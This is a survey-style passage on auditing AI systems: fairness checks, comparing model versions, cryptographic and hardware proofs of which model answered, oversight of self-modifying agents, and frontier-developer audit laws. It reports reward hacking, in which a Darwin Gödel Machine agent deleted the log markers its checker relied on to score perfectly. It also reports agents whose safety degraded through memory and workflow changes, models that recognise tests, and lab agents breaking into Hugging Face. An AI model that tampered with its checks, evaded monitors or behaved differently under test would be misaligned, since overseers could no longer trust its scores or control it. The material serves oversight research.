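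*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes a later method that avoids reconstructing the model, which companies may want to keep secret. The auditor learns only how the model's decisions compare between groups. One version still works if the company falsifies some answers to hide a gap, as long as the chance of falsifying any comparison stays below one half. The auditor cannot check this condition from the answers alone.

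### Comparing versions where they disagree

An update can preserve statistical parity and still make the model less accurate. To check for this, an auditor needs correct answers, or *labels*, which often require paid experts. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces this cost by labeling only cases on which the old and new versions disagree. When the versions agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases cannot affect the difference in accuracy.

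Suppose two versions answer yes or no on the same 10,000 cases and disagree on 200. The new version is right on 120 of these and the old one on 80. Accuracy has therefore risen by

(120 − 80) / 10,000 = 0.4 percentage points.

The auditor needed 200 labels instead of 10,000. Even without labels, the auditor would have known that accuracy on these cases could not have fallen by more than 2 points. The improvement is probably real, since the 95% margin of error is about 0.3 points either way.

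Balachandran's procedure, called DISCERN, applies this idea to a continuing stream of cases:

1. The auditor sets a tolerance, such as a loss of 1 percentage point in accuracy, and runs both versions on every new case.
2. If the rate of disagreement is reliably below the tolerance, the auditor certifies the update without any labels.
3. Otherwise the auditor obtains labels for a random selection of the disagreements. If each has a one in four chance of selection, each labelled case counts four times.
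4. After every case, the auditor recalculates the range of plausible losses in accuracy. The verdict is "safe" when the whole range is below the tolerance and "regression" when it is entirely above zero. Until then, the audit continues.

DISCERN uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value. The auditor can therefore check the interval after every case and stop at any time. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would be too narrow for this, because repeated checks make it more likely that at least one interval misses the true value, and the auditor could stop at that one.

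"Safe" means that any loss is smaller than the tolerance. If accuracy falls by half a point and the tolerance is one point, both verdicts are correct, and the auditor reports whichever the evidence supports first.

The auditor may use another AI model to decide which disagreements should have a higher chance of selection. A bad choice wastes labels but does not invalidate the result. But the guarantee no longer holds if selection depends on the label itself, for example when staff label cases because users have complained about the outcome.

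Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of versions, most of them small classifiers. In the main trials, it detected 98.6% of losses of at least 2 points and never flagged a version that was no worse. With a tolerance of one point, 56% of the audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. Audits in which the two versions disagreed more needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when labelling every case. Disagreement alone was a poor predictor of harm. One change meant to make models more efficient reduced their accuracy by a median of 14 points.

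The method requires access to both versions, but a supplier may already have withdrawn the old one. It works best for tasks with a definite answer, such as classification, and does not cover open-ended chat, where someone has to judge the quality of each response. If the incoming cases change, the auditor must restart the calculation regularly, because a range based on old cases may be wrong for new ones.

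The same idea applies to statistical parity, which needs no labels because it depends only on the decisions. If two versions disagree on 2% of men and 2% of women, the gap between the groups' rates of favorable decisions can change by at most 4 percentage points. An auditor who can run both versions on the same applicants can calculate the new gap directly.

### An error budget for a series of updates

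Each audit has some chance of a false verdict, and these chances add up over many updates. Balachandran limits the total by giving each audit a share of one *error budget*. If the shares shrink fast enough, a fixed budget can cover an unlimited number of updates.

For a total budget of 5%, the auditor can give update number *k* a share of 5% × 6/(π²*k*²). The first audit then gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%, and the shares never add up to more than 5%. Later audits are stricter and so need more labels, but the number grows slowly. By the method's main formula, the tenth audit needs about twice as many as the first.

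The budget limits only false verdicts, so a series of updates judged "safe" can still add up to a large loss of accuracy. The auditor should therefore also compare each version with the original, as with medical devices.

### Proving which model answered

All these methods assume that the auditor knows which model is answering. But a company could give the auditor one model and the public another, and outsiders seldom have the files needed for a hash check.

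Cryptography offers a way around this. A *commitment* is a short published code that binds the company to one set of weights without revealing them. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Used together, they work as follows:

1. The company publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. The auditor sends the test cases.
3. The company returns the model's answers and a proof that the committed weights produced them.
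4. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment.
5. After release, the company can attach similar proofs to its answers, so that users can check that they come from the audited model.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to benchmark results, so that users do not have to trust a developer's claims about them. The method would also reveal the switch in the table of applicants, because the new model could repeat all the audited answers but could not produce valid proofs for the old commitment.

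Checking a proof takes far less work than running the model, because the checker can test a long calculation at random points. If someone claims to have multiplied two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and columns, repeating the calculation the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead multiply both sides of the equation by the same random list of 1,000 numbers, which takes about three million. If the claimed result is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems for language models extend this principle to the whole calculation, so the checker doesn't need the weights.

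Such proofs work with whole numbers, whereas language models normally use rounded decimals whose last digits can depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. The company therefore has to convert the model to exact integer arithmetic. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. For two related models, the integer versions scored within 2 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. If the company serves the original model but proves results for the integer version, the proof does not cover the model people use.

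### What a proof costs

Proofs have become practical for much larger models. The zkLLM measurements in the table come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the measurements for FlashProve, Anthropic's system, come from Solberg. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Time to produce a proof | Size of the proof | Hides the weights |
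|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B (7 billion parameters) | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion) | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a calculation as to perform it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a normal server takes to process the same input. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random choice of words, while a FlashProve proof by default covers only the most likely next token after a passage.

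Sable costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, which is affordable for an audit. Proving all 5,400 calls in Facchini's audit of one model would cost about $350, even if every call were that long. Proving every answer from a popular service would be far too expensive, but random checks would often be enough. If a company used another model for 1% of its answers, proofs for 300 randomly chosen answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the other model, and would cost about $19. This works only if the company doesn't know in advance which answers the auditor will choose.

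Sable suits open-weight models because its proofs leak a little information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them.

Checking only parts of each calculation takes even less work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that commits to all of a model's intermediate values and reveals a few of them. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, but a single check may miss a substitution. Song's system also checks samples, and it works with the decimals that servers normally use. At its default setting, a company could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% makes the proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

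Researchers are also working on proofs that a developer trained a model as claimed. Such proofs could show that an update followed an approved procedure. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources these proofs would need for models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding up measurements of individual operations.

### Testing inside trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. Its processor can sign a report containing a hash of the loaded software, and outsiders can check the signature remotely. This process is called *remote attestation*. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes it for AI systems that assess grant applications.

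Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this hardware to run a test without revealing the test cases to the company or the model's weights to the auditor. The company loads its encrypted model, and the auditor loads encrypted test cases and the test program. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the test cases and the program. An auditor could run a hidden test like NIST's this way. People who later use the model in the same kind of environment can check that its hash matches the one in the audit.

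The prototype tested a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on three benchmarks. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. The prototype produced fewer than two tokens per second. Most of the extra cost came from the lack of a graphics processor in the secure environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about fivefold with graphics processors that support secure computing.

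Trusted hardware runs the model directly, so it avoids most of the work of a cryptographic proof, but everyone has to trust the hardware's maker. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack this kind of hardware, and a successful attack could expose the weights and the test cases or falsify the report. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers. This makes the result more reliable but gives attackers more places to steal the weights and test cases from.

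### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof or signed report shows that a particular model produced particular answers, but not that the test was suitable. The test cases may differ from those the model handles in use, the labels may be wrong, or the developer may have trained the model on the test questions. For example, a company that tests hiring software only on graduates of one university can obtain a valid proof of the impact ratio even though the ratio is meaningless. The auditor still has to choose the criterion and the test cases.

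A company can also test 20 models privately and publish the proof for the one with the best score. The auditor can prevent this by requiring the commitment before revealing the test cases and by recording every attempt.

A model that detects when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did, can behave differently in use while its commitment stays the same. The proof also covers only the parts the company has committed to, which may not include the standing instructions or the filters. A proof of the model's calculation also cannot show that information from an outside database is true.

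Every update to the weights needs a new commitment, and the old test results do not apply to the updated model. A company could run a comparison like DISCERN inside trusted hardware and include both versions' hashes in the signed result. The auditor would then know that the new version is at most slightly less accurate than the old one, without seeing either.

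## Agents that rewrite themselves

A cryptographic commitment fixes a model's weights, but an AI agent can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same. An agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the code around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory and controls the order of its steps. An agent with permission to edit its harness can do so during ordinary work, without a new release by its maker.

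Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, distinguish four parts that an agent can change:

- the model, by inventing practice tasks and training on them
- the memory, by saving notes on past tasks and consulting them later
- the tools, by writing a small program for one task and reusing it, or by downloading one
- the workflow, for example by producing three answers and choosing one

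### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a programming agent that edits its own harness. They started with a simple agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and edit files. Each round of the process had five steps.

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers with few offspring had the best chance, but it could pick any of them.
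2. The parent examined the logs of its own test results and proposed an improvement.
3. The parent wrote the improvement into its code, which produced a new agent.
4. The system tested the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it did well.
5. If the new agent still ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Keeping weak agents paid off, because the ancestors of the best agent included two that had scored below their own parents.

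After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, a separate run raised it from 14.2% to 30.7%. One useful change was a tool that replaced a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. The improvements also carried over to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks with the original harness and 59.5% with the evolved one.

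The agents could not change the language model, the tests or the rule for choosing parents.

### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to work on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes made up a test run with passing results instead of running the tests. To detect this, they had the harness put special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points.

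One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications. Against its instructions, it had removed the log markers that the checker used to detect imaginary tool calls. Another agent took genuine countermeasures against such calls but scored 1.67, so anyone comparing only the scores would have chosen the wrong agent.

The researchers saw less of this behaviour when they hid the checking code from the agents than when they left it visible. Hiding the code did not stop the behaviour entirely, because the agents still controlled the log that the checker used.

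*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) searched the published records of several self-improving agents for edits that compromised how a system ran, scored, selected or recorded its versions. The AI auditor, GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged at least one such edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds. The final best agents still contained an average of 3.5 flagged edits.

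These figures do not mean that the agents cheated in 63.1% of rounds. The definition of tampering ignores an edit's purpose and whether it raised the score. The auditor also made mistakes in a trial with planted edits, where it found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. At that false alarm rate, if errors were independent, about 48% of rounds with ten harmless edits would have at least one false alarm. Wang and colleagues checked only a sample of the findings by hand.

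### What researchers have built since

Later systems changed how agents are chosen and what they may edit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the performance of its descendants, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure turned test logs into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. Its system's score rose from 0.060 to 0.372 at designing rewards for training a simulated robot, and from 0 to 0.710 at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers. The second gain looks larger than it was, because the first agent scored zero by failing to answer in the required format. The agents could not change the scoring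 method.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI. In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites of a research agent and accepted seven. It accepted a rewrite only if the agent's solutions scored better on data the agent had never seen. The company's human-designed agent proposed the rewrites, so the system was not fully rewriting itself.

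On a separate set of tasks, the share of cases where the agent raised its score without a real improvement fell from 55% to 32%. In an earlier study of programming agents, included in *SpecBench* (2026), a similar measure rose from 26.4% to 57.8% as optimisation steps increased from 10 to 100. The hidden grade may explain part of the difference, but the two studies used different agents and tasks.

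### Safety before and after self-modification

An agent that changes itself can get better at its tasks but worse at refusing harmful requests. Shao and colleagues tested agents for this before and after the agents changed themselves, then tried a simple fix, usually an extra sentence in the agent's instructions.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: lessons from programming tasks | Refusals to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
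| Memory: records of past cases in sales, service, medicine and finance | Actions against the interests of users or the business | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow: 20 rounds of optimisation | Refusals to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

For the second row, the researchers wrote the past cases themselves, so the result shows what a misleading memory can do but not how often agents acquire one. In the third row, the new workflow produced three answers and combined them, a seemingly harmless design that tended to favour the most detailed answer. For a harmful request, that was often the most dangerous one.

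Models that trained on their own practice tasks also became less safe. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. In a test of tools that agents make themselves, agents did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then a similar one with a hidden security risk. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases, because the tool they had made was flawed or they used it in a flawed way.

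An agent's safety can decline suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent behaved safely until some point between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It inferred that refunds lead to good ratings, and its safety then dropped sharply.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories from harmless tasks only. On BrowserART, a test of harmful requests to web-browsing agents, the share of requests that succeeded rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks.

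A longer prompt alone did not have this effect. In a second experiment, memories raised GPT-4o's rate to 51%, but extra instructions of the same length left it at 38%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the content of the memories, which describe how to complete tasks but not when to refuse. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer, but they then completed fewer harmless tasks. *MemEvoBench* (2026) likewise found that unsafe behaviour dropped substantially when researchers removed the evolved memory.

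All these results come from laboratories and simulations, often with older models, so they do not show how often products in daily use become less safe. Zhang and colleagues did not deploy the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced.

*From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. It describes a group of software-writing agents that revised their own written rules across several projects, with human approval for each change. Some of the automatic checks failed without warning, often because of stray spaces, line endings or an input with more than one item. The human effort needed did not decline by itself. The paper provides evidence about how well the controls worked, but not about how customers' products change.

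### A machine that proves each change beneficial

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes part of its name from a much stricter design. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved the rewrite useful. One part of the program works on its task while another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what is known about its environment, and a *utility function*, the quantity it should maximise. A typical choice is the expected sum of future rewards,

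*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)],

where *r*(*t*) is the reward now and *T* is the end of the machine's life.

The machine searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than keeping the current one. The utility of keeping the current program includes the chance of finding a better one later, so a proven switch is the best choice available if the axioms are true. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the part that searches for proofs.

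Such proofs are hard to obtain for a real agent. A new testing tool may help a programming agent or confuse it, depending on how the language model was trained, and nobody has axioms that predict this. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also sets a limit in principle, because any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must pass up improvements whose benefit it cannot prove and, because its time and memory are limited, those whose proofs are too long to find.

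An auditor would also be concerned that the proof is about utility. If the utility function rewards sales and leaves out privacy, the machine could correctly prove that a rewrite is beneficial even though the rewrite exposes customers' data.

### Rice's theorem and its limits

No general tool can take the code of any new version and decide correctly in every case whether it meets the requirement. This follows from *Rice's theorem*, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

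Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program ever prints a certain password. Someone could then write a program R that runs the checker on R's own code. R prints the password if the verdict is that it never will, and otherwise stops without printing anything. The verdict is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

R can refer to its own code because of Kleene's recursion theorem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes this result as a standard tool for building self-referring programs. The same argument works for any other property the theorem covers. R imitates a program without the property if the verdict is yes, and a program with it if the verdict is no.

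The theorem rules out only a checker that accepts every program, always finishes and never makes a mistake. A tester can still restrict the design, as with a slot machine that may choose only among prize tables whose payback a laboratory has calculated. A tester can also let the checker return "don't know" and reject those changes, which blocks some harmless changes but lets no harmful ones through. The Gödel machine takes the second approach, making only changes it can prove beneficial.

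The tester can also check a small program that restricts the agent, rather than the agent itself. For example, a customer-service agent may be free to rewrite itself, but every refund must pass through a separate program that blocks payments above $100. To establish that no refund exceeds $100, the tester has to verify that program and confirm that the agent cannot alter it or pay by another route. The agent's own code doesn't matter for this requirement, but it does for one that no simple barrier can enforce, such as "gives customers accurate advice".

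### What an outside tester could require

Five procedures could help an outside tester to keep track of an agent that changes itself.

| Procedure | What it verifies | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen snapshots at intervals | How the copied version behaves on the test cases | A full test each time | The agent changes between tests |
| A complete log of changes | What changed, when and why | Storage and review | The agent omits or falsifies entries, or reviewers miss a harmful change |
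| Tests before each change takes effect | That the change does no clear harm on the cases tried | Computing time and delay | The cases miss the harm, or changes cause harm in combination |
| Limits on what may change | That the protected parts are still the tested ones | Lost improvements | The harm comes from a part that may change |
| A checker the agent cannot edit | That the agent has not rewritten the pass mark | A separate, secure system | The checker has a flaw, or the agent controls its evidence |

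A snapshot has to include the memory, tools and instructions as well as the model. Its timing also matters, because an agent that failed at round 60 of the customer-service simulation would have passed a test at round 50. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, unsafe behaviour rose sharply at the start and then stayed high, so the first snapshots should come early. After that, it makes more sense to schedule them by the number of changes than by the number of days, because a busy agent may change more in a week than an idle one does in a year.

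A log helps a tester find the cause of a failure and restore an earlier version of the agent. AI auditors can review the log cheaply. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, the model Luna located 74.9% of the planted tampering for about $8. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, located 86.7% for $244 but raised more false alarms. Software outside the agent's control should write the log, since an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by changing what its log recorded.

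In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested agents' changes to themselves before adopting them. The agents wrote new rules for themselves after failures. A separate program replayed up to three earlier failures and two earlier successes with the new rule in force, and kept the rule only if at least one failure improved and nothing else got clearly worse.

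Of the 383 rules rejected because of these replays, 211 fixed the original problem but damaged something that had worked before. A tester who checked only whether the agent had fixed its mistake would have accepted all 211. The whole system cost 1.72 times as much to run as the unmodified agent and took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

Two earlier successes are a small sample. If a rule breaks 10% of the tasks that used to work, two tasks chosen at random from that group have only a 19% chance of including a broken one. A 95% chance requires 29 tasks. On one benchmark, the researchers could not replay old tasks and used a weaker test, which rejected no rules.

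Rules that passed separately could also do harm together. In one series of tasks, as the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, the agent went from slightly better than the unmodified version to slightly worse. Tayebati and colleagues also tested all the rules together, but this test missed the decline, which was small and spread over many tasks. An error budget would not help here because it cannot make up for missing test cases.

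Limits on what an agent may change work much like a medical device's change plan. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that deployed agents not alter their own weights, and that any new skills use only tools already approved. Such limits remove some risks, but the agent whose refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% had changed only its memory. Memory is also open to attack. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) warns that a few poisoned training tasks can lead an agent to write a permanent rule that switches off security checks.

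The same work advises that an agent should never control its own permissions, grader or audit logs. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent built on this principle. The system rejects any edit that changes a protected file by even one byte, and holds changes with suspiciously large gains for review. Even so, two of the grading programs written by its human operator had flaws that an agent could exploit for a full round before anyone fixed them.

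The checker also needs updating, and after an update, a higher score alone doesn't show whether the agent improved or the test got easier. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes running the old and new checkers on the same frozen versions of the agent and comparing both with a protected reference. If the new checker is stricter, the tester must also re-test archived versions before the system uses them again.

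Changing an agent can make its safety guard unreliable even if the guard itself stays the same. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) argues that accepting an update should include checking whether the guard's assumptions still hold. For example, a guard that assumes a robot can stop within half a metre may fail after an update that makes the robot move faster.

For the customer-service agent, a tester could verify the $100 refund limit once and store it where the agent can't change it. A separate checker would log every change and try it on at least 29 hidden cases, which the tester would replace regularly. The tester would run a full test on a frozen copy after the first ten changes, then after every 50, and whenever someone altered the refund limit or the checker. These intervals are arbitrary, and the tester should shorten them if the full tests keep finding problems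 that the checker missed. An agent that recognises tests could still pass them all, so the tester would also need a sample of its real conversations.

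## Audits of frontier AI developers

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An evaluator who tested only OpenAI's released products would not have examined it.

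*Frontier developers*, such as OpenAI, are the companies that build the most capable AI models. A new Illinois law and several proposals call for audits of each such company as a whole. Unlike the EU's conformity assessment of a high-risk system, these audits also cover models that only staff use, protection against theft, and how managers decide what to release.

### What a test of one model misses

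Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for judging a whole company by one of its parts. The part may be as safe as the auditor reports while the company as a whole is not. They describe four ways this can happen:

- *Another model is riskier.* A developer keeps many versions at once, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product.
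- *The surroundings change.* The same weights can become more dangerous if the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool.
- *Safe parts combine badly.* A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation, yet help with it when a program splits the task into many small steps.
- *Security is weakest somewhere else.* A company may protect its public service well and its stored weights badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

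Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the AI systems, the computing hardware and the company's decision-making together. Auditors can use hardware records to find work that nobody mentioned. If a developer has 100,000 chips and can account for only 80% of their running time, the rest is equivalent to 20,000 chips running full time, which could hide a large training run. Interviews and meeting records help auditors check whether staff follow the written rules, for example whether managers delayed a release after a failed safety test.

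### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin only on 1 January 2028 (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

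The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers". California's SB 53, which is very similar in scope, uses that term for companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Illinois sets no minimum level of activity in the state. A developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there.

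Each year, the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the part of the law on *frontier AI frameworks*, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The auditor's report must

- describe whether the developer complied
- recommend improvements
- assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework

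The auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, and must have access to all necessary materials. In return, it must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must publish the redacted report with a summary of the findings, and describe and justify the redactions as far as it can without revealing the redacted information.

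The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive only the redacted report. The developer must keep the full version while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but the law gives no state body an explicit right to see it. An official who suspects that a redaction hides a serious failing would need some other legal power to find out.

Violations of the law carry civil penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The law does not allow members of the public to sue, but it protects employees who report violations.

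### A requirement that each developer writes

The law requires a framework to address topics including risk assessment, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of using models internally, but each developer decides what to promise on them. DLA Piper's summary of the audit provisions mentions no common test or pass mark, and Krywko reports that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit.

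Suppose two developers test whether their models help novices plan a biological attack. Developer A's framework forbids release if a model gives serious help in more than 2% of trials, while Developer B's sets the limit at 10%. Both models give serious help in 5% of trials, and both developers release them. An auditor would report that A broke its framework and B complied, although the two models are equally dangerous.

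Developers therefore have a legal reason to promise little or to write vaguely. Publishing the frameworks may counteract this, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare them and see when a company weakens its own. The state agency can also issue guidance, which may narrow the differences between frameworks.

In Illinois, an auditor can find a violation, but findings may not be comparable between companies. New York's hiring law has the opposite design. It sets a fixed formula but doesn't require a particular result.

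An audit of the framework can nevertheless cover events that other rules miss. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger the reporting requirement in California's SB 53, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Since an Illinois framework must address internal use, an auditor could ask whether the company had followed its own rules for such experiments.

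The yearly audit schedule is slow for this industry. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, but it does not need another audit until the next yearly one is due. A company that releases a model every two months would release six models between audits.

### Other American proposals

Other US measures differ in who would choose and supervise the auditors.

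| Measure | Status | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia SB 384 | Enacted in 2026 | State officials study whether independent verification organisations would work |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft by two members of Congress, one from each party | The federal government licenses and oversees the organisations, and developers hire them |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 | Audit requirements within a civilian-led federal system |
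| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Companies voluntarily hire auditors |

The draft Great American AI Act would address a weakness of the Illinois law by letting a federal agency withdraw the licence of an auditor that was too lenient. But developers would still choose their auditor from the licensed organisations.

California legislators proposed two other approaches in 2025. SB 813, as drafted that spring, would have let private organisations chosen by the state certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct. A legal defence gives companies a reason to volunteer for an audit, but it also makes a lenient certifier more attractive, so a scheme like SB 813 would depend on close supervision of the certifiers.

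The FRONTIER Act responds partly to secrecy in Washington. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street, also quoted by Nolan, criticised the administration's approach as a de facto licensing system negotiated in private.

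### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with President Trump in September. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the commitment's four points focus on independent audits and internal controls, and that the United States is continuing to rely on self-regulation.

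The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on dates in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company promised | Due |
|---|---|
| A safety monitoring team made up of its own staff | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
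| Minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal only) | 31 January 2027 |

The accord will put auditors in place a year before Illinois requires them. But the commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the companies may hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards they will be audited against are due. The auditors could use that month to criticise the drafts, but if they help write the standards, they will later have to judge the results of their own advice.

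### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. One auditor may have spent three weeks sending questions to a model, while another may have spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* so that readers can see how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor cannot rule out | Cost |
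|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with and without its filters; a few internal documents and interviews | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Some model internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions and of computer use; interviews in several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
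| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; power to examine any part of the company | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout the company; hardware inspections; unannounced visits | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

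At level 1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says. A typical finding would be that, in three weeks of testing, the auditor found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. It might conclude that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. Only the two highest levels are designed to catch deliberate deception by the company.

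Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets.

The higher levels were not yet feasible. Level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if major investment began soon. Both depend partly on immature technology, such as cryptographic proof of how a company trained its model. Level 4 would also need hardware that can prove which computations it has performed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that countries might one day need level 4 to verify an agreement on AI safety.

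Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may have a professional interest in more auditing. The levels are still useful to critics of the industry, because they make it harder for a company to present a short black-box test as a full audit.

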